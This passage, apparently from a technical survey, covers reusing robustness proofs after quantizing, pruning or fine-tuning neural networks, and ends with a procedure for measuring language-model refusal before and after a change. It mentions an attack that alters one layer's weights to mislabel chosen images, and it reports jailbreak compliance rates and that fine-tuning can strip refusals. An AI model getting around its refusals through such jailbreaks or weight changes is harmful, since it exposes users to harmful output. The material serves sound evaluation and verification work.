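and the property carries over if m is larger than 2e. With m = 0.8 and e = 0.3, a margin of 0.2 remains. Old scores of 2.0 and 1.2, for example, become 1.7 and 1.5 at worst. At e = 0.4 the two classes could tie, and above that the label could change.

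The old proof has to give a value of m that holds across the whole region. A verifier that only returned "true" has shown that the margin is never negative, which doesn't guarantee any room for changes to the weights. The margin at x\* can't be used instead, because the margin is usually smaller elsewhere in the region. A developer who expects to change the network should therefore ask for a lower bound on the margin when first certifying the network.

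Repeated changes use up the margin. After one change with e = 0.3, the remaining 0.2 does not cover another change of the same size. Comparing the latest version directly with the original may then help, since the two changes may partly cancel.

### Bounding the difference directly

Finding e by computing a range for each network's output and subtracting the ranges is very imprecise, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. With both inputs in [0, 1], the earlier score 0.26x₁ − 0.24x₂ lies in [−0.24, 0.26]. After rounding to 0.25x₁ − 0.25x₂, it lies in [−0.25, 0.25]. Subtracting the old range from the new one gives [−0.51, 0.49]. Subtracting the formulas first gives −0.01x₁ − 0.01x₂, which lies in [−0.02, 0].

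Differential verification applies this idea to every layer. Let x be the activations that enter a layer of the old network, and let d be how far the new network's activations differ from them. If the weights change from W to W′ and the constants from b to b′, the difference after the layer's sums is

W′d + (W′ − W)x + (b′ − b).

The first term passes on the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the effect of this layer's changes. A ReLU then keeps the difference if the neuron is on in both networks and removes it if the neuron is off in both. In the remaining cases, it can shrink the difference but cannot enlarge it.

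Paulsen and colleagues introduced this method in ReluDiff (2020). When the bound is too wide, the tool splits the input region and computes a new bound for each part. Their second tool, NeuroDiff (2020), replaces some of the ranges with linear formulas, which give tighter bounds. Both tools require the two networks to have the same architecture.

The size of the change the method tolerates depends on the network's depth as well as its weights. Suppose each layer can double the difference it receives and adds up to 0.001 of its own. After seven layers, e is 0.127, well below a margin of 0.8. If each layer adds up to 0.01 instead, e is 1.27, which exceeds the margin, so the old proof is no longer enough.

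ReluDiff and NeuroDiff don't cover the rounding of intermediate results. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) gives a small example in which the largest error is 0.044 if only the weights are rounded and 0.067 if the intermediate results are rounded too. QEBVerif adds the error from rounding intermediate results to the difference at each layer and also accounts for clamping.

The tool has an interval version, which stores a range for each difference, and a symbolic version, which stores linear formulas in the network's inputs. Zhang and colleagues compared both with plain subtraction on an aircraft-advisory network. For each number of bits, they had 25 claims, one for each combination of five inputs and five error limits between 0.05 and 0.4. Each input could vary by up to three steps of its 8-bit grid.

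| Bits | Proved by subtraction | Proved by QEBVerif, intervals | Proved by QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

At 10 bits, the symbolic version narrowed the average range of the difference from 3.67 to 0.01 and took about one second per claim, twice as long as subtraction. At 4 bits, it was much worse than subtraction because the large rounding errors build up in its formulas. Wider input regions also weaken it, and at 10 bits it proved only 5 of the 25 claims when the inputs could vary by 26 steps.

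QEBVerif also handled an MNIST network with about four million weights, but at 8 bits it proved only 27 of 150 claims, while subtraction proved none. The error limits in that test ranged from 1 to 8, so even a successful proof guarantees an unchanged label only if the old margin was above 2 for the tightest limit, or above 16 for the loosest.

If these bounds fail to prove a claim, QEBVerif encodes both networks as an integer program and searches for an input on which they differ by too much. Given enough time, this search gives a definite answer. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) reports that a later equivalence checker by Huang and colleagues (2024) splits such problems into parts that run in parallel on a computing cluster.

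QEBVerif's final result covers only the output of the predicted class, but the 2e rule needs a bound for every output. In the earlier example, knowing that the right score stays above 1.7 does not guarantee the right prediction if the competing score could rise to 1.8. The tool's first stage computes a range for each output, so a developer can take the missing bounds from there.

### Starting from the middle of the old proof

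In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) reuse intermediate results instead of bounding the difference between the original and changed networks. Their tool, FANC, builds proof templates. A template is a region of activations at an intermediate layer for which a verifier has proved that the remaining layers always produce the right output.

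In the paper's example, x₁ lies in [0, 0.1] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.4]. The first layer computes 5x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₁ − 5x₂, so the first result lies in [1.5, 2.5] and the second in [−2, −1]. To build a template, FANC runs a single input up to this layer, draws a box around the result and enlarges it as long as the verifier can prove the property from the box. Suppose this gives [0.5, 3.5] for the first result and [−2, 1] for the second.

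FANC must first check that the new network's later layers still produce the right output for every point in the template. It then computes the range of the first layer's results for each input region and checks that they lie inside the template. If they do, the proof is complete. For example, if rounding turns the first sum into 4x₁ + 5x₂, its range becomes [1.5, 2.4], which still fits. If the second sum becomes 5x₁ − 6x₂, its range of [−2.4, −1.3] extends beyond the template.

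FANC therefore adjusts the template before making these checks. It runs the original input through both networks and widens the template in the few dimensions where the results differ most. If a region still doesn't fit, the verifier continues to the last layer as usual, so a failed transfer wastes time but doesn't prevent a proof.

The method saves time when many input regions share a template. For example, to prove that no change to a 2 × 2 patch of an MNIST image alters its label, a verifier must check 729 patch positions. Ugare and colleagues did this for a seven-layer int8 network with templates at the second layer, and 91 percent of the regions fitted a template. On average, the verifier therefore passes through about 0.91 × 2 + 0.09 × 7 = 2.45 layers instead of seven. This should make it 2.9 times as fast, and the measured speed-up was 2.6 times.

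Across the quantized networks, which had between 1,400 and 8,960 neurons, the median speed-up was 1.55 and the highest 4.1. These figures exclude the time to build the templates. For a developer who verifies the original and one quantized version, the total speed-up ranged from 0.99, a slight slowdown, to 2.35.

The templates help less as more weights are pruned. With 60 percent of the weights removed from the seven-layer MNIST network, FANC was still 2.8 times as fast as verifying from scratch. At 70 percent the speed-up fell to 1.09, and at 80 percent FANC was slightly slower. The speed-up also depends on the network. For a CIFAR-10 network with the same number of neurons, it was only between 1 and 1.14 after int8 conversion alone.

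A developer can estimate the benefit beforehand by running some inputs through both networks and finding the largest relative change in any layer's activations. In the seven-layer MNIST network, this change was 10 percent after removing 60 percent of the weights and 16 percent after removing 70 percent. The threshold doesn't apply to other networks, though, since a convolutional MNIST network also reached 16 percent and still had a speed-up of 1.48.

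FANC gives no overall speed-up for ordinary local robustness, where every pixel can change at once, because each image then has too few input regions for a template to save more time than it takes to create. The int8 networks in the tests converted their weights back to floating point before computing, so the proofs do not cover integer arithmetic.

### Reusing the search tree

Incremental branch and bound can reuse an exact proof of local robustness. The old search produced a tree that splits the problem by whether particular neurons are on or off, and each leaf is a case the verifier proved. Every input still falls into one of these cases after the weights change, so if the verifier can prove each case for the new network, it has proved the whole claim again.

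If the old proof's tree has 100 leaves, it has 199 nodes, so a verifier that starts at the leaves avoids up to 99 bound calculations. If the bound for a leaf is now too loose, the verifier splits that case further. The new search can also leave out splits that hardly tightened the bounds in the old tree. Ugare and others published such a method in 2023.

Soundness does not depend on the size of the change, but a large change can alter which neurons are most important to split, and the old tree then saves little work. As with FANC, the result is a full proof about the new network, so repeated updates don't use up a margin.

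### Counting disagreements under noise

Randomized smoothing makes reuse simpler because its certificate depends on a single probability. Let p again be the probability that the old classifier gives a noisy copy of x the winning label. If the old and new classifiers disagree on at most a share z of the noisy copies, the new one gives that label with probability at least p − z. Its certified radius is therefore at least

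σ · Φ⁻¹(p − z),

provided that p − z is above one half. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the old radius is 0.5 × 1.645, or 0.82. If z = 0.02, the new radius is 0.5 × 1.476, or 0.74.

Estimating z often takes fewer samples than estimating p again, because shares close to 0 or 1 are easier to estimate than shares near one half. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) report in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* that estimating a share of 5 percent to within 0.5 percentage points with 99 percent confidence takes about 41,500 samples, while a share of 50 percent takes about 216,900.

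Their program stores the old classifier's answers and the random seeds that produced the noise. It recreates some of the same noisy images, runs only the new classifier on them and counts the disagreements. It uses an upper confidence limit for z, so z is never zero. If the classifiers agree on all of 10,000 images, z is about 0.0007 at 99.9 percent confidence. Either estimate can be wrong, so their error probabilities add, and a certificate built from two 99.9 percent estimates holds with 99.8 percent confidence. When p is very close to 1, the program estimates it again for the new classifier, because using z would not reduce the work.

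For int8 conversion and for pruning 10 percent of the weights, z averaged 0.01 or less on the larger networks. With σ = 1, certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images for a 110-layer int8 network took 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, for the same average radius. The savings on ImageNet were proportionally smaller. Certification took 22.45 hours instead of 27.82 for an average radius of 0.875, and 40.58 hours instead of 53.93 for an average radius of 0.90.

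Heavier pruning can make the method slower than starting again. When Ugare and colleagues removed 20 percent of the weights from the ImageNet network, certification took about 15 percent longer on average at two of the three noise levels (a speed-up of 0.87). In their tests, the method also helped only when the new run used less than about 70 percent as many samples as the original. With more samples, a fresh estimate gives a larger radius because it doesn't subtract z.

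### Proving similarity for most inputs

A bound on the largest difference can be too strict for a developer who accepts rare deviations. SimCert (March 2026) instead certifies that the old and new outputs differ by at most e on at least a share γ of the inputs in a region. It tracks the difference layer by layer, as NeuroDiff does. SimCert replaces each pruned neuron with one that outputs zero, so that the two networks' layers match.

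The result is a pair of linear formulas that enclose the difference. SimCert then bounds how often these formulas can exceed e. For this step, the earlier tool PROVEN uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of possible values. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also depends on the variance and gives a better bound when the difference is rarely far from its average.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with one input x, spread evenly over [−1, 1]. The difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and e is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees similarity for 13.9 percent of the values of x and Bernstein's for 23.6 percent. Both figures are very cautious, because the two formulas guarantee similarity for 78 percent when used directly. The upper formula never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is below about −0.56. This exact calculation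 is easy for one input but becomes harder with many.

The main test of pruning used a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 neurons and let 30 random pixels vary. The table compares the largest radius that NeuroDiff certified for all inputs with the radii for 99.99 percent of them.

| Share pruned | Allowed difference e | All inputs | 99.99%, PROVEN | 99.99%, SimCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
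| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

Allowing the guarantee to fail for 0.01 percent of the inputs thus enlarged the radius by 9 to 20 percent. The radii for different pruning levels aren't comparable, because Li and colleagues allowed a larger difference for heavier pruning. On MNIST, with 15 pixels varying and a guarantee for 99.99 percent of inputs, SimCert obtained a radius of 0.032 for a three-layer network and 0.017 for a four-layer one, compared with 0.021 and 0.012 for PROVEN. SimCert also gave tighter bounds on the share of similar inputs for all 45 aircraft-advisory networks.

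SimCert cannot carry over a proof against attackers, because they would search for exactly the remaining 0.01 percent of inputs. It is better suited to random disturbances, provided that they follow the distribution in the certificate.

### What this means for fine-tuned models

The experiments with QEBVerif, FANC, incremental smoothing and SimCert all used quantized or pruned networks. Li and colleagues name fine-tuning as a possible use of SimCert but did not test it. The mathematics does not depend on why the weights changed, so a developer could try these methods on a fine-tuned network with the same architecture.

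Fine-tuning may leave much less of the old proof to reuse. If it changes the labels of 20 percent of the noisy copies in the smoothing example, p − z falls to 0.75 and the certified radius falls from 0.82 to 0.34. If it changes 45 percent, no certificate remains. Smoothing also works best with networks trained on noisy images, so fine-tuning on clean images could raise z even if the new task has little to do with x.

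Before choosing a method, the developer can estimate with little compute how much the network has changed, by counting disagreements between the old and new networks or comparing their activations. All these methods need the finished new weights, but certifying all nearby weights in advance gives the developer a limit on how far fine-tuning can move them.

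## Certifying a region of weights before an update

The methods in the previous section need the finished weights, so every update has to wait for a new proof. A developer can instead certify a region of weights around the current ones before updating. If an update would leave the region, the developer moves it back to the region's edge.

### A box around three numbers

Take a classifier with the weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. For the input (1, 1), its margin is

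2 · 1 − 1 · 1 + 0 = 1,

and the label is right as long as the margin is positive. If each of the three parameters may move by up to r, each can lower the margin by r, because both inputs are 1. At r = 0.3, the worst margin is 1 − 3 × 0.3 = 0.1. The certified region is therefore a box, with the first weight in [1.7, 2.3], the second in [−1.3, −0.7] and the constant in [−0.3, 0.3].

Suppose fine-tuning on a new task changes the weights to 1.2 and −1.4 and leaves the constant unchanged. The margin is now −0.2, so the label is wrong. Clipping moves each weight to the nearest value in the box, which gives 1.7 and −1.3 and a margin of 0.4. Clipping requires no new proof and no data from the old task. Training programs usually clip after every training step rather than once at the end, so that the other weights can make up for those at their limits.

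The box also covers rounding the original weights to any grid with steps of up to 0.6, since this moves each weight by at most 0.3. But if the weights are fine-tuned and then rounded, the combined change to each weight must stay within 0.3. If the developer rounds the clipped weights to multiples of 0.5, they become 1.5 and −1.5, which lie outside the box, and the margin falls to 0. The only multiples of 0.5 inside the box are the original weights, 2 and −1, so rounding to stay inside it would undo the update. The box also doesn't cover rounding of activations. If the device rounds the margin of 0.4 to a whole number, it returns 0 even though every weight is inside the box.

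The average of two models in the box is also in the box, so the certificate covers this kind of merging. It does not cover combinations of regions that different people certified separately. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (2026) describes a method in which participants train on their own data and then combine regions of weights, with a new verification of each combined region. The verification allows both the inputs and the weights to vary, and it accepts a region only if the correct class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest possible score by a set amount. Every network in an accepted region is therefore locally robust, whereas the box above covers only one input.

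### How the certified radius shrinks with depth

In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) looked for the largest ε for which changing each weight in a layer of a multilayer network by up to ε cannot change an image's label. Part of their motivation was an attack that slightly changes one layer's weights so that the network mislabels chosen images but still labels most others correctly.

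If only one layer changes, its input activations are known exactly. The program encloses each later ReLU between two straight lines and computes a lower bound on the margin. This bound falls as ε grows, so the program can find the largest ε it can certify by binary search. Changes in several layers are harder to handle because a changed weight in a later layer multiplies an activation that has also changed.

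The table shows the results for a ten-layer network trained on MNIST. It also gives the largest change the attack made to any weight in the same layer.

| Changed layer | Certified change per weight | Largest change by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |

The certified change shrinks by a factor of about 4,000 from the last layer to the seventh, while the attack's change falls by less than half. Weng and colleagues conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable, but also say that the bounds become looser as they pass through more layers. The attack figures suggest that this looseness accounts for most of the drop in the certified change.

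For example, suppose a neuron adds up 100 activations, half with a weight of 0.1 and half with −0.1. If each activation is uncertain by 0.01, interval arithmetic makes the sum uncertain by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1, ten times as much. This worst case may be impossible because the activations all depend on the same changed weights, but interval arithmetic ignores that dependence. After three such layers, the uncertainty is a thousand times as large. Boxes of weights add to the overestimate because they bound each weight separately, as Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstract Gradient Training*. However, interval arithmetic takes at most four times as long as the ordinary calculation.

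A change in the last layer avoids this amplification. A program that searches for a large certified region will therefore give the last layers wide intervals and the first layers very narrow ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that the early layers of a deep network can become effectively frozen.

These radii can be too small to cover even a change of number format. Rounding weights between −1 and 1 to 8 bits moves them by up to 0.004, about 2,000 times the certified change for layer 7. Converting a weight near 0.05 to fp16 can move it by 0.000015, about seven times the certified change. A developer who only wants to convert such a network is better off verifying the converted version.

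Weng and colleagues used their radii to guide quantization, without guaranteeing the result. They computed the radius for 100 training images and usually limited each layer's rounding to the median radius, which exceeds the certified radius for about half of those images. On photographs of house numbers, this raised an eight-layer network's test accuracy by around 10 percent compared with quantization without the limit. For a six-layer network at 6 bits, a limit of twice the largest radius reduced accuracy only from 83 to 82.7 percent. With a limit of ten times the largest radius, accuracy was 76.1 percent. Updates that leave the certified region are thus often harmless, though nobody has proved that they are safe.

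### Nested boxes for a sequence of tasks

A network that learns several tasks in turn tends to get worse at the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, limit it with a method called InterContiNet. Each task gets a box of weights that lies inside the previous task's box. The final weights then lie in every box, so they still meet the accuracy guarantee of every earlier task. (One inequality in the paper's second theorem is printed the wrong way round, but this argument doesn't depend on it.)

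For each weight, the program stores a centre W and a radius ε. When a new task begins, it computes the new centre as

W = W\* + tanh(μ) · ε\*,

where W\* and ε\* are the old centre and radius, and training adjusts μ. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no value of μ can push W out of the old interval. The new radius can be at most the distance from W to the nearest edge. If the old interval is [1.7, 2.3] and the new task moves the centre to 1.8, the new radius is at most 0.1, and the interval shrinks to a third of its width or less.

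The program first trains the centres with the radii fixed. It then fixes the centres, sets the radii as large as possible and shrinks them until the worst accuracy in the box meets a threshold set by the developer. In one test on pictures of clothing, the network had an accuracy of 95.3 percent after the first task. A threshold of 95 percent guarantees a minimum accuracy of 0.95 × 95.3, or about 90.5 percent, on that task, however many tasks follow. With a threshold of 5 percent, the guaranteed minimum is below 5 percent, but the network stayed above 90 percent on the first task throughout.

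A higher threshold makes the boxes shrink faster and leaves less room for learning. The next table shows average accuracy after five two-class tasks, when the network must choose among all ten classes and isn't given the task an image comes from. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and Learning without Forgetting come with no guarantee. EWC penalizes changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks, and Learning without Forgetting keeps the new network's outputs close to the old one's.

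| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one task after another | 19.0% | 19.9% | 15.6% |
| EWC | 18.9% | 19.9% | 11.8% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 49.4% | 39.5% | 13.9% |
| InterContiNet | 40.7% | 35.1% | 19.1% |
| Training on all tasks together | 98.5% | 82.5% | 82.7% |

InterContiNet does fairly well among these methods but falls far short of training on all tasks at once. Its results depend heavily on the setting. When the network is told which task each image belongs to, InterContiNet reaches 98.9 percent accuracy on MNIST and 72.6 percent on CIFAR-10, where Learning without Forgetting reaches 93.0 percent.

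The guarantee also covers only the training images, not new ones. To save time, the program estimates the worst accuracy from the last few batches, so a strict certificate would require checking the finished box once more. The method excludes batch normalization because later training would change the stored statistics in ways that nobody can bound in advance. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest freezing those statistics after the first task. They also warn that a very long sequence of tasks could shrink the box to nothing, although their network could still learn at the end of a 20-task sequence.

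### Searching for a large and useful region

InterContiNet stops at the first box that passes, even if a larger one exists. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest locally invariant domain, the connected region of weights introduced earlier in which the average score φ never exceeds δ. Finding the largest region of any shape is intractable, so they search among simple shapes. For boxes, the problem is to maximise

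size(T) subject to (1/N) · Σ φ̄(T, xᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ δ,

where φ̄(T, x, y) is the worst score that interval bound propagation allows for one example anywhere in T.

They solve it with a primal-dual search, which puts a price λ on breaking the limit:

size(T) + λ · (δ − (1/N) · Σ φ̄(T, xᵢ, yᵢ)).

The program alternates between changing the box to raise this total and adjusting λ. If the box grows until the average exceeds δ, λ rises until shrinking the box raises the total. If the average is below δ, λ falls and the box can grow. The search scores each box by the probability assigned to the right class, because the score has to change smoothly. The final check of the box uses the actual accuracy.

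The largest box may not be the most useful one. In the example with weights 2 and −1, the program could let the first weight move by 0.8 and the other two parameters by only 0.05 each. The worst margin is again 0.1, but the volume is less than a tenth of the original box's. But if the new task mainly requires lowering the first weight to 1.2, only the smaller box allows it.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues saw the same effect in practice. The boxes kept growing for 1,000 steps, but those that left the most room for the second task appeared early. The search seems to favour weights that hardly affect the output, because these can change a lot without harm. The program therefore saves several boxes as it runs and stops early. During the next task, it can choose the box that gives the lowest loss after clipping.

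If a developer has some data resembling the next task, called a lookahead buffer, the program can use it to estimate which weights that task needs, allocate the whole margin to them and freeze the others. In a test on MNIST with two digits per task, accuracy on the second task was 0.20 when no weights were favored. It reached at best 0.39 when the program used the old task to estimate which weights to freeze, and 0.73 when it used the buffer and froze 82.5 percent of the weights.

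The size of the gain is uncertain because the standard deviation over 15 runs was between 0.15 and 0.18, and because 82.5 percent was the best of seven frozen shares tested. With 95 percent frozen, accuracy fell to 0.07 or less. A wrong guess about the next task leaves the model less able to learn, but it cannot invalidate the certificate, because the program verifies the box whatever its shape.

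As tasks are added, the intersection of their regions can only shrink. A developer who has kept examples from the old tasks can avoid some of this shrinkage by searching for a new box around the current weights, with a separate accuracy limit for each task. This box may extend beyond the old ones. With 15,000 stored examples, the method outperformed A-GEM, an established method that also reuses old examples, on the version of the MNIST test in which the network must tell all the digits apart.

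### Which data certify the region

A region that passes on a sample of N examples might fail on new ones from the same source. At first sight, the region makes this problem much worse, because it contains infinitely many networks and some of them might have been lucky on the sample. But φ̄ assigns each example a single number that covers the entire region. For every θ′ in T,

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ E[φ̄(T, x, y)],

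so one application of Hoeffding's inequality to φ̄ is enough. With 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the correction is √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. With the 200 examples per task that the program draws from the buffer for each new search, the correction is 8.7 points.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues derive this correction for held-out data, but their published algorithm uses the same dataset to train the network and to compute the region. The search widens the box until the worst cases in that dataset barely pass, so new examples could easily do worse. If the final check also uses this dataset, the certificate covers only those examples, not the rest of the task.

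The developer can fix this with little effort by setting some data aside, using the rest to find a box, and running the final check on the data set aside. Saving several boxes makes the correction slightly larger. The MNIST experiments allowed for ten saved boxes. If all ten certificates must hold at once with 95 percent confidence, the correction with 10,000 examples is 1.6 points, instead of 1.2 for a single box.

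The bound is also conservative, because it uses the worst case for each example separately. Suppose the network labels one example correctly if a constant is above −0.2 and another if the constant is below 0.2. In a box from −0.3 to 0.3, at least one of the two labels is always right, so the accuracy never falls below 50 percent. But each example is mislabeled somewhere in the box, so φ̄ counts both as errors and guarantees only 0 percent accuracy.

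### What the experiments updated

On MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated every layer of a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. They report accuracy comparable to that of methods without guarantees. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds with their method, 70 seconds with InterContiNet and 16 seconds with ordinary training. They attribute most of the extra time over ordinary training to the search for the region, but by their figures the search took 13 of the 27 additional seconds. Clipping presumably took much of the rest.

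For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on the first task. According to the main text, they then updated only its final linear layer, but the appendix describes a small network on top of the frozen ResNet. The main text also lists the tasks as five random pairs of classes, while the appendix lists four chosen pairs, such as cats and trucks. In either version, the guarantee holds only while the layers below stay frozen, so it would not cover ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network.

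The tests with language models are narrower still. The models turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that a linear classifier uses to detect hate speech or sentiment. For hate speech, the researchers trained the classifier on one collection of online comments, certified a box for its weights and then updated it on five other collections. For sentiment, they started with English and then used other languages. They report useful lower bounds on accuracy in the original task, and accuracy on new tasks that sometimes matched or exceeded that of an EWC baseline.

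A linear classifier is the easiest case for interval bounds because each weight appears only once in the calculation, which makes the bounds exact for a single example. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified the accuracy of a small classifier. They did not change any language model or test generated text. They describe the results as evidence that guarantees can preserve alignment in systems built on language models, but the results don't show that a model would still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning.

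The accuracy measure in the language tests also needs a larger statistical correction, because the developer has to bound the error for each class separately. The measure averages the accuracies for each class so that a rare class isn't ignored. If 1,000 of 10,000 test comments were hate speech, the correction at 95 percent confidence would be 4.3 points for that class and 1.4 for the other, or about 2.9 points for the average.

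### Safe policies in two grid worlds

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. The method starts from a list of every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state, such as a step into a hole. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is on the list. The method then searches for a box of weights in which the agent's most probable action is safe in every safety-critical state. Anisimov and colleagues call this box a Rashomon set. During training on a new task, the method clips the agent's weights to the box after every update.

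The search can't directly use the rule that the most probable action must be safe, because small changes to the weights usually leave that action the same. It uses the total probability of all safe actions instead. In a state with k safe actions, this total must exceed

k / (k + 1).

With two safe actions, the limit is 2/3. If their total probability is above that, at least one of them has a probability above 1/3 and the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3, so the most probable action is safe. Below the limit, raising the safe total can still lead the agent to choose an unsafe action. If two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, the agent chooses a safe action. If the probabilities change to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the agent chooses the unsafe action.

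In the first test world, Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole, and the new task moves the holes. In the second, Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples on a 5 × 5 grid and must avoid poisoned ones. The table shows averages over ten runs after the agent has learned the new task. The first three columns of results are for the old task.

| World and method | Critical states with a safe choice | Episodes without a violation | Old-task reward | New-task reward |
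|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, no restriction | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, no restriction | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, a few unsafe choices ruined most episodes because the agent kept passing through the squares where it made them. In Poisoned Apple, the unsafe choices were in states that the agents never reached, so the certificate made no difference to their behaviour. It also didn't preserve their skill at the old task, where the reward fell from 1.96 before the update to 0.91 afterwards, the same as without any restriction. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the box contains an agent that reaches the goal in either task, since an agent can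 be perfectly safe by standing still.

The comparison with EWC is somewhat uneven. The paper gives results for only one strength of the EWC penalty, and a stronger penalty might have preserved more safe choices. EWC also doesn't use the list of unsafe actions, which SafeAdapt needs for its proof.

On a larger 8 × 8 Frozen Lake grid, the agent chose safely in 49 percent of the critical states without any restriction, in 79 percent with EWC and in all of them with SafeAdapt. The restriction now made learning harder, and the average new-task reward was 0.88 instead of 1.00. Each run ends with a reward of 0 or 1, so ten runs can't average 0.88, but seven successes in eight runs would average 0.875, which rounds to 0.88. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

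The proof assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. An agent that samples actions according to their probabilities could still choose an unsafe one. The proof also covers only the old task, so an agent certified to avoid the old holes is not guaranteed to avoid the new ones.

Most importantly, the list of unsafe actions has to be complete, because the certificate doesn't restrict any action the list omits. For a small grid, a rule such as "never step onto a hole" can generate the list, so engineers don't have to write it by hand. But the method requires a finite number of states and checks all the critical ones, so it doesn't yet apply to a robot arm that moves continuously.

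## Measuring the safety behaviour of language models before and after a change

Developers have only measurements, not a certificate, of a language model's refusal of harmful requests, so they can check a change only by testing the model before and after it and comparing the answers. Such tests show that fine-tuning can remove most refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful, though the result depends heavily on how the developer trains the model. In recent tests, rounding to 8 bits had little effect, while rounding to 4 bits made models refuse more in some cases and less in others.

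### The test procedure

A developer can run the comparison as follows.

1. Choose the prompts before making the change. Include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.
2. Run both versions with the same system prompt. Run the changed model in the format that users will get, including the number format and the software.
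3. Sample several answers to each prompt. To judge a training recipe rather than one finished model, also train several models with different random seeds.
4. Let a judge, usually another language model, label the answers without knowing which version wrote them, and check a sample of the labels by hand.
5. Test general abilities too, because a damaged model can fail to refuse simply because it no longer follows the conversation.
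6. Repeat the comparison with a change that should not matter, to see how much the labels vary anyway.

The comparison should be paired, which means comparing the two versions' answers to each prompt and not only their overall rates. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, sent 400 jailbreak prompts to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and to a 4-bit version of it. The original complied with 45.0 percent and the 4-bit version with 34.8 percent. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the 4-bit version complied on 13. If quantization had no effect on the rate, each of these 67 prompts would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split this uneven would occur about once in two million tests.

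If the label changes on a share d of n prompts, the 95 percent margin of error for the change in the rate is roughly

1.96 · √(d / n).

With d = 67/400 and n = 400, the margin is about 4 points. Two separate samples of 400 prompts would have given a margin of almost 7 points, and reducing it to 4 would have required three times as many prompts. The developer needs about 3,800 prompts to measure a change to within one point when 10 percent of the labels differ.

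Labels on individual prompts change even when the rate doesn't. In a second test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Rounding three models to 8 bits changed the label on 3 to 10 percent of the 562 prompts, but the rates moved by at most 1.2 points, within the margin of error. As with the answers about Feynman, a rounding difference can change an early word and everything after it. A single prompt changing from refusal to answer is therefore poor evidence that the change weakened refusal.

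### What a perfect score allows

Suppose the changed model refuses all of 300 harmful prompts. If its true failure rate on such prompts is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so a perfect score still allows a failure rate of about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at that rate succeeds with a probability of 63 percent.

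A perfect score before and after the change also doesn't rule out a small loss in safety. If fine-tuning raises the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, the changed model still has a 22 percent chance of passing all 300 prompts. Harder prompts are more informative. Llama-3.2-3B complied with nearly half of Kaya's jailbreaks, so the test could detect a change in either direction.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that nothing changed. Kaya claims equivalence only if the whole 90 percent interval for the change lies within 5 points of zero. The 4-bit version of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B passed this test for prefilled replies when an automated judge labelled them, with an interval from −3.6 to +0.4 points. With human labels, the interval ran from −10.8 to +0.3 points, which was too wide to tell whether the change was within 5 points.

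### Checking the judge

The automated judge can affect the result as much as the model does. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand and found that the judge agreed with 78 to 90 percent of the labels, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge classified 21.1 percent of the prefilled replies as harmful, compared with 38.3 percent under the human labels. Many replies reached the 128-token limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended not to count these. The 4-bit version complied more often by both measures, but the estimated increase was 6.2 percentage points with the judge and 19.4 with the human labels. Only one person labelled the replies, so the human figures may also contain errors.

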